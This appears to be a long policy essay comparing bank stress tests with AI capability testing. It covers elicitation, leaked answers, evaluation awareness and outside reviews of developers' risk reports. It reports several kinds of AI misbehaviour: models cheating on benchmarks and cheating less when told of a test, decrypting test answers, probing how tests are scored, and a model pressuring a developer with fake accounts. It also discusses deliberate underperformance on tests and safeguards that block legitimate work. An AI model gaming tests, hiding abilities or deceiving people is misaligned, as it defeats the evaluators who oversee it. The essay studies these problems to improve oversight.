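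The tests of Opus 4 were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier that year, the company chose to protect its next frontier model. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need the protections, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic expected a later model to come close. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to get practice in running them. It also reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

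The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards, because an attacker would need help many times over a long project. It also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks, monitored use of the model, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. The outside testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found fixes for them.

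Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights. The company also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice.

Of these safeguards, the security controls most resemble bank capital. They protect against anything a thief might do with a stolen model, including things that no test examined, whereas the classifiers stop only the misuse they were trained to recognise.

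### OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model could do this.

The test results were mixed here too. The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about virology experiments. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but below the experts' median of 42%. The biosecurity group SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent would be most useful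 to graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They said that beginners would still need practical skills and that some of its mistakes could set a user back by months.

OpenAI added safeguards because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the last can pass a threshold without ever seeing a large change. Anthropic also acted on uncertainty, adding safeguards because it could not rule out the ability in one model.

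### A trial in a real laboratory

Writing a plan is much easier than growing a virus, and Anthropic had warned that its uplift trial was a weak substitute for the real task. It also funded longer studies of practical laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test so far of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose which participants could use AI models and which had only the internet. The models, which included Opus 4, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off.

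The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people who used them more did not do better at growing cells.

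Because only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about a third of the time. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through nearly every procedure, even when they did not finish.

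The 1.4 figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2.53, because the first measures success in the lab and the second measures the quality of a written plan. Still, the gap suggests that the plan-writing test overstated how much Opus 4 would help a novice in practice. Biology experts and skilled forecasters also expected too much, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Developers rely heavily on expert judgement in red-teaming, so this error is a reason for caution about that method too.

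Safeguards can be useful even if the danger that prompted them was overestimated. The 2009 stress test projected loan losses well above the first year's actual losses, but the capital that banks raised still made them safer. The laboratory trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, or about an attacker with more skill and patience than a student volunteer. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the trial's design.

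### The thresholds in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that puts less weight on whether a model passes a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards (the reports developers publish on a new model's tests and safeguards). Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the 2025 threshold and concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

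Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, so it assumes that its most advanced models have and applies safeguards to them accordingly. Because these safeguards no longer depend on a test score, they work more like the minimum capital requirement that every bank must meet.

A test could still change a decision about CB-2, and those decisions have been getting harder. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5 expanded safeguards, restricting research that could serve both medicine and weapons, and did the same for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biology rated its help at a median of 2 out of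 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time, and none gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reaches the same conclusion. The company treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it performed much like Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as other recent models.

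Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it had not reached CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

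Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. Anthropic has not said what number of days or feasibility score would put a model over CB-2, which is a serious gap in the method. A bank, by contrast, can calculate what a worse stress test result will cost it. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. OpenAI responded to gradual progress in 2025 by adding safeguards early, and Anthropic's expanded safeguards partly do the same for CB-2.

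Safeguards can block legitimate work, which gives developers a reason to loosen them. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Fable, the public version, has strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply for Mythos, which has fewer. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to plan how to rewrite a widely used genetics program in another programming language. The safeguards blocked the request at once and offered an older model instead.

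*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The model still blocked work in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. The percentage alone does not show whether the model became more dangerous. If only one of every 1,000 blocked requests came from an attacker, a more accurate filter could let 850 harmless ones through and still stop the attacker, while a filter that was merely looser might let the attacker through too.

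### Who can impose consequences

The Federal Reserve could block a bank's dividends after a bad stress-test result, but no authority has a comparable power tied to an AI capability test. Developers also write the thresholds themselves. Anthropic calls its policy "a voluntary framework" and brought new versions into force on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Frequent revision can help, since OFHEO's mortgage model became useless partly because nobody updated it. But OFHEO was a regulator, whereas an AI developer that revises a threshold is changing a limit on its own business.

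The US government has used both voluntary and compulsory measures. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to a Lawfare article (2026) on what it calls the administration's de facto licensing of AI models. The same month, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both. Patro explains that Anthropic could then serve them only to US citizens, which excluded some of its own staff. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's citizenship, so it withdrew both models. It restored them on 1 July, after negotiations.

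That was a far more severe consequence than any bank has faced for a stress test result. But it does less to discipline developers, because export-control law does not tie the power to a capability test. A developer cannot know in advance which result would lead to a withdrawal or which safeguards would prevent one, so it has little reason to test more carefully.

The European Union has gone furthest towards making tests binding. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and make them restrict or withdraw a model. But the act sets no score at which a developer must add safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the accompanying code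 of practice, under which each developer defines its own levels of risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic has included CB-1 and CB-2 in such a framework as well as in its voluntary policy. The law still allows a developer to weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

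### Whether the tests caused the safeguards

Developers might have added the same safeguards without any tests. A biological attack that investigators traced to a chatbot would ruin its maker, and Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes safety seriously. Developers also win praise for caution. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. The law is a less likely cause of the 2025 decisions because neither the European nor the Californian duties had taken effect, although both companies knew the European ones were only weeks away.

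One reply is that Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together but protected them differently. The company's reputation and legal position were the same for both, but Sonnet 4, which scored lower in the uplift trial and the virology tasks, kept the older, weaker protections. This resembles the comparison of heavily and lightly questioned banks in the 2016 European test. The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Anthropic had planned from the start to protect its most advanced model, and Sonnet 4 was not that model.

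In 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology but not in cybersecurity, because it performed about as well as o3 on cybersecurity tests, below the threshold. A company that cared only about looking careful would have had little reason to make that distinction. OpenAI may have been more worried about biology, but by August 2026 it was treating its new models as "High" in both, which is what one would expect if test results influenced the classification.

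Testing can also add to the reputational pressure on a company. A published system card gives journalists, customers and regulators something specific to ask about, and a company that has admitted it cannot rule out a danger would find it hard to justify doing nothing.

The evidence would be stronger if a developer had planned to release a model without extra safeguards and then changed course after a bad test result, as Citigroup did after the Federal Reserve rejected its capital plan. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is not quite such a case, because the company had made its plan before it finished testing Opus 4. But it made that plan partly because of the test results for Sonnet 3.7.

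## How set-up and test recognition affect AI results

Anthropic used test scores to help decide that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Such scores depend on the model, but also on the tools and time the tester allows, whether the model was trained on similar questions, and whether it recognises that it is being tested. Some of these effects are large enough to move a model's score across a capability threshold.

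### One model, several scores

An AI agent works through a scaffold, which is software that connects the model to its tools and organises its work into steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. With the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. With the second, it took turns as planner, worker and reviewer. With the third, it wrote a full plan before acting. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at 86 of the harder questions. The table shows the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, for four of the models.

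| Model | All runs | Without runs hit by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |

The fault stopped many of the Claude models' runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds, and the "all runs" column counts those runs as wrong answers. The last column, which leaves them out, is probably closer to the real effect, though dropping runs can also change which questions count. The simplest scaffold had somewhat different tools, so Starace cannot say how much of the gap came from the tools. This hardly matters to anyone relying on the score, because the tester chooses both the scaffold and the tools.

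Among the Claude models, Opus, the most capable, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Starace also cites an older comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation. If a developer had required safeguards for models that scored above 50%, only the more thorough elicitation would have shown that this model needed them.

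Computing time also affects results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that allowed models far more tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, than published tests usually do. The researchers work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On a set of expert-level mathematics problems, for example, they raised the limit from about 1 million tokens per attempt to 10 million, and on an exam of specialist knowledge from 64,000 to 5 million. The models could also revise and resubmit their answers.

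Scores rose substantially in mathematics, specialist knowledge, hacking and command-line work. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. A developer that compares each new model with the last at the same small budget may therefore see a small improvement where a larger budget would show a big one.

In part of the experiment, the testers told the model whether each answer was right and let it keep trying. An attacker breaking into a computer gets that kind of feedback immediately, while someone growing a virus might wait days for it. Small budgets are therefore probably a more serious problem in tests of hacking than in tests of biology.

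More computing time does not always raise scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised agents' scores on hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve their investigations of past attacks. When investigating, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key clue. Starace also describes a study by Gringras in which scaffolds made little difference to scores on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same. Testers have to measure the effect of set-up for each test rather than apply a standard correction from another.

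### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with one set-up and 45 with another, including 30 that it solves with both. A user with both set-ups can solve 55, provided they can tell which answers work. Adding another set-up can raise that number but cannot lower it, so the score from any single set-up is a minimum for what a resourceful user could do. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they used only simple methods that work on any test and did not tailor them to each one.

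*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't specify how they were elicited is a claim about only one testing configuration. This applies especially to claims that a model cannot do something.

A score can still be too high if the stand-in task is easier than causing the real harm or if the model has had access to the answers.

### Leaked answers and tuned models

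Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which often includes test questions. If a model can solve half the questions on a 100-question test, and the answers to 20 have leaked into its training data, it will score about 60 instead of 50. A model can also find leaked answers during a test. Answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, are scattered across academic papers and blog posts that may appear in a model's search results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

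A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous chatbots. The model that earned this ranking was an experimental version optimised for conversation. TechCrunch reported that the public version ranked 32nd. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch.

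Trying many versions raises the best score even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good models get scores that differ only by luck, the highest score will average about two standard deviations above their true level.

Chatbot Arena measures popularity, and a high score helps to sell a product. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards would prefer a low score, which it can get by putting little effort into elicitation. Tuning a model to the test is a bigger worry in tests of behaviour, such as whether the model cheats or ignores restrictions, because a good score makes the model look safe. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes in a personal capacity that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game such tests (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

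Economists could test a similar suspicion about European banks by running their old loss models on the 2016 scenario. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check whether good behaviour on familiar tests carries over to unfamiliar ones. A researcher writing as peralice (2026) did this on a small scale in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark built to tempt models into cheating, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice tentatively thinks it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Fable 5.2 may just be better at noticing when a situation is a test, so these results don't show that Anthropic tuned it to such benchmarks.

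### How evaluators measure test recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, so the simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Developers typically report this rate in their system cards, using another AI model to search the text, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

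How often models recognise that they are being tested varies widely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its own tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched its developer's intentions. The model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and reports that the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

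A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers look at its internal activity as well as counting its written remarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained simple classifiers on the activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use that information.

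Anthropic's method is meant to answer the second question as well. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

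| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures depend on a judge's reading of indirect evidence, and they come from audits of behaviour rather than tests of capability. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives almost no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better or worse, or make a different but equally safe choice. Readers cannot correct the audit results for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

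### How much recognition changes behaviour

peralice measured the change directly, by adding one line to a prompt that told the model it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single test environment and took a couple of days, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the line.

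In contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar situations during real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models often guess a test's purpose wrongly and act on that guess.

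The two results are compatible because they concern different models and tasks. Together they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks. An earlier experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem also found that the effect varied in size and direction between models.

The uncertainty has already made one important result hard to interpret. During a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in the institute's tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training would make the newer models safer in real use too, but greater awareness of being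 tested may not.

Models may also try to find out how a test is scored. OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 did this, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Deliberate underperformance

Test recognition matters in a capability test mainly if the model then holds back, which evaluators call sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to deal with than weak elicitation, because a sandbagging model can fail every attempt, however many the tester allows.

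Even a modest chance of sandbagging weakens a clean result. In the earlier example, a clean result from a good test left a 2.4% chance that the model had a dangerous ability. If a model with the ability has a 10% chance of hiding it, the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, and the chance that the model has the ability despite a clean result rises to 4.5%. If the chance of hiding is 20%, that figure rises to 6.5%, which is enough to require safeguards under the 5% rule in the example about Claude Opus 4.

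There is much less evidence about how often models hold back on purpose than about how often they recognise tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model's training. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back on purpose, though the review detected many cases of cheating. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. The approach also depends on the model's written reasoning being honest, and a model that can recognise a test without writing that down might be able to hide other things.

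Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also listed two limitations, that hidden capabilities might be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believed.

### How evaluators respond

One response is to leave a wide margin below the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The experiments on set-up suggest that a margin of 12 points may be too narrow in the invented example from the start, where the threshold is 60, because changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 points. A margin of 28 would require safeguards for every model scoring 32 or more, including many harmless ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, which would help to set the margin. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, its limit is higher than the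 test measured. But a margin doesn't help if the model can deliberately control its score.

Keeping test questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it may still recognise the general style of a test. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes also removing descriptions of specific tests and monitoring systems from training text. The argument rests mostly on intuition so far, and Cam's group is still running experiments. The proposal would avoid one drawback of keeping bank stress-test models secret, because human critics could still read about the tests and find their faults.

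Anthropic has altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its tendency to say that it was being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. Running every important behaviour test with and without this kind of change would give a rough measure of how much better a model behaves because it recognises the test, which is close to what cheema wants Anthropic to publish. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only with the developer's help.

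Outside testers have less reason than a developer to want a comfortable result, but they depend on the developer for access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team in October 2026, and it could not veto the risk analysis they published. Anthropic could still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. But Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to judge their reasoning, partly to expose any evaluator that is too friendly to its client. Redactions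 on this scale make that check difficult.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In several reviews during 2026, METR has agreed with Anthropic that risk was low but criticised Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. In March it accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions. However, METR (2026) thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is closer to a backtest than anything in the laboratory, but a developer cannot have it before release.

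The October review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing.

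The low-risk conclusion therefore rests largely on what the models could not do, which is what capability tests are worst at establishing. Showing that a model is too limited to be dangerous requires an upper bound on its abilities, but a test score is usually a lower bound. The conclusion can still be reasonable if the models fall far short of what a catastrophe would require, but it becomes less secure as they improve.

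Anthropic's models may have been improving faster than its own thresholds indicated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

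## Which parts of the defence carry over to AI

A bank still has capital to absorb some of a loss that its supervisor underestimates, but METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models posed a low risk would protect nobody if it were wrong. The argument from precedent therefore depends more on what protects people when a test is wrong than on whether the two kinds of test have similar flaws.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

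Judge calls stress testing one of the most important regulatory innovations to come out of the 2008 crisis, but says its benefits depend on the conditions in which regulators run it. In 2009, regulators could base the scenario on hardships the economy already faced, and they had a backstop. AI evaluators mostly lack both advantages, so the success of the 2009 stress tests is weak evidence about AI tests.

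Drawing on eight case studies, one of them by Judge, Microsoft contrasts aviation and medicine, where products undergo strict tests before release, with cybersecurity and banking, where tests may be used more to understand risk than to trigger enforcement. This account of banking fits the European stress tests better than the American ones, whose results set a legal requirement. Microsoft's contrast also omits the most important use of capability tests, which is deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

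In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes borrowing bank supervision as a whole rather than the stress test. Developers could legally train the largest models only if they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. They would begin by spreading good safety practices between companies, and could later delay a release or revoke a licence. Wills argues that supervisors need this discretion because fixed rules for AI would soon be out of date. The longer paper behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that such discretion is risky and justifies it only where no other kind of regulation would work.

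Bank supervisors have numerical rules to guide their discretion, which AI supervisors would lack. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that supervisors once decided in practice how much risk of bank failure to accept in exchange for more lending. Capital and liquidity rules now set that level of risk numerically. No comparable rule specifies how safe an AI model must be, so Wills's supervisors would have to set the standard as well as judge whether a developer had met it.

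Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, copies the banking rules most closely. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies, often before releasing them. People who found a danger would report it to a government clearing house, which would alert specialists able to respond. Developers would also have to add safeguards according to three measures, one of which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

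**Effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40 (100 × 0.8 × 0.5). Isolating it from other systems might cut its reach to 0.01 and its score to 0.8. Mehta would set a minimum reach for powerful models, because someone could connect an isolated model later.

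The moving scale can lower a model's score without the model becoming any less dangerous. If another company builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's measured autonomy falls to 0.4 and its score to 20. A bank's risk weights, by contrast, do not drop when a rival makes riskier loans. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage and would also tighten requirements across the industry whenever capabilities rose quickly, which might make up for the lower score.

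### The claim that banks have not gamed the tests

The evidence suggests that banks have gamed stress tests to a substantial degree, although optimists about the precedent deny it. Macro hedges cut some American banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and tested banks' capital ratios rose in the quarter that counted for the tests, then fell back. European banks' new loss models in 2016 also favoured the banks, though by an uncertain amount.

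The optimists can point out that regulators gave large banks failing grades, and that Schneider and colleagues found the biggest trading banks faced the toughest tests. This is evidence against favouritism by regulators, but it doesn't rule out gaming, because banks can do that on a tough test too.

The weaker claim that gaming did not cancel the rise in capital is easier to defend. Til Schuermann's article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) reports that common equity across the US banking system rose from 4.8% of assets at the end of 2006 ($486 billion against $10.1 trillion) to 8.9% at the end of 2024 ($2.1 trillion against $23.6 trillion). These ratios use total assets, so banks could not have produced the improvement by choosing favourable risk weights.

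Schuermann calls stress testing the biggest cause of the increase in bank capital in the United States but does not separate its effect from that of the Basel rules. According to the rough estimate from Kohn and Liang's figures, the test accounted for less than a third of the rise in risk-weighted capital. Either way, tested banks became safer even while some were gaming the test. An AI developer might also become safer while gaming its tests, but only if its safeguards protected people as reliably as capital protects a bank.

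### Eight points of comparison

The table compares bank stress tests with AI capability tests on eight points that affect the two defences. The verdicts are inferences from the cases, since nobody has tested them directly.

| Point | Banks | AI developers | Does the defence hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to impose consequences | Regulators can raise a bank's capital requirement | The EU can order a withdrawal; the US acts case by case | Holds if developers know what a bad result will lead to |
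| Measurable buffer | Capital, counted in money | Different safeguards with no common unit | Fails |
| Backstop | Public money, in the US in 2009 | Delay, or safeguards prepared in advance | Holds before release, if the developer can afford to wait |
| Loss history | Decades of ordinary losses, few crises | Short, with little evidence about severe harm | Fails for severe harm |
| Independence of the tester | Supervisors run the test or challenge the banks' figures | Developers run most tests | Holds if outsiders can make their own estimates |
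| Reaction of the tested party | Managers may game the test | Developers may game it and models may hold back | Holds if the model cannot hide its abilities |
| Speed of change | Tests every year or two | New models every few months | Holds if new abilities trigger new tests |
| Reversibility | Money can repair most losses | Some harm is permanent | Fails for permanent harm |

The European Union has the clearest authority. The European Commission says that since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it and require the developer to reduce a risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. But the law sets no score that would trigger action, so developers cannot predict when the office would use these powers.

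American developers know even less. The executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government reportedly completed the framework for using the test in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Conner (2026) considers it an open question even which models the framework covers. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and the Brennan Center (2026) calls the ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 chaotic.

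Classifying the questions makes the test harder to game, but keeping the consequences secret only stops developers from preparing for them.

An outside tester would make AI capability tests more independent, even if it knew less about each model than the developer did. Bank supervisors also know less about each bank than the bank itself does, but Schuermann points out that they can compare banks with each other, which no single bank can do. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could likewise notice if one company's elicitation produced unusually low scores.

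Government testers can have reasons to avoid finding problems too. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official, argues in another article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that supervisors who find widespread weakness also expose their own failure to prevent it. Similarly, an AI agency that had approved last year's models might be slow to find that they were dangerous. To counter this, a body with no role in approving models could run some of the tests.

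A loss history is harder to get for AI. Banks record loan losses every year, which made the backtest by Philippon and colleagues possible. There are very few cases of severe AI misuse to count, and developers replace each model before it has a long record. Testers could try their methods on models with known abilities to learn how often they miss an ability, but not how often someone would use it to do harm.

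Reactions to the test matter more in AI because both the developer and the AI model can react. A bank's managers can change their loss model, but the mortgages in the test do not respond to it. An AI model may detect a test and deliberately underperform even if its developer wants an honest result, and better incentives for the developer would not solve that.

Mehta estimates that AI develops over weeks to quarters, while a credit cycle takes years. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, with two other models in between. A fixed annual test would have missed most of these models. Mehta therefore proposes basing the basic requirements on recent trends and tightening them immediately if a model crosses a threshold announced in advance. The same approach would have suited Silicon Valley Bank, which grew much faster than the testing schedule allowed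 for.

Before release, a developer's backstop is to delay the model. Competition discourages delay, so a company is most likely to do it if its rivals face the same rules. Mehta notes that a central bank can flood the financial system with money in a panic, but after an AI disaster, nobody has a comparable way to contain a misbehaving system that has spread.

### Whether testing pushes developers towards lower risk

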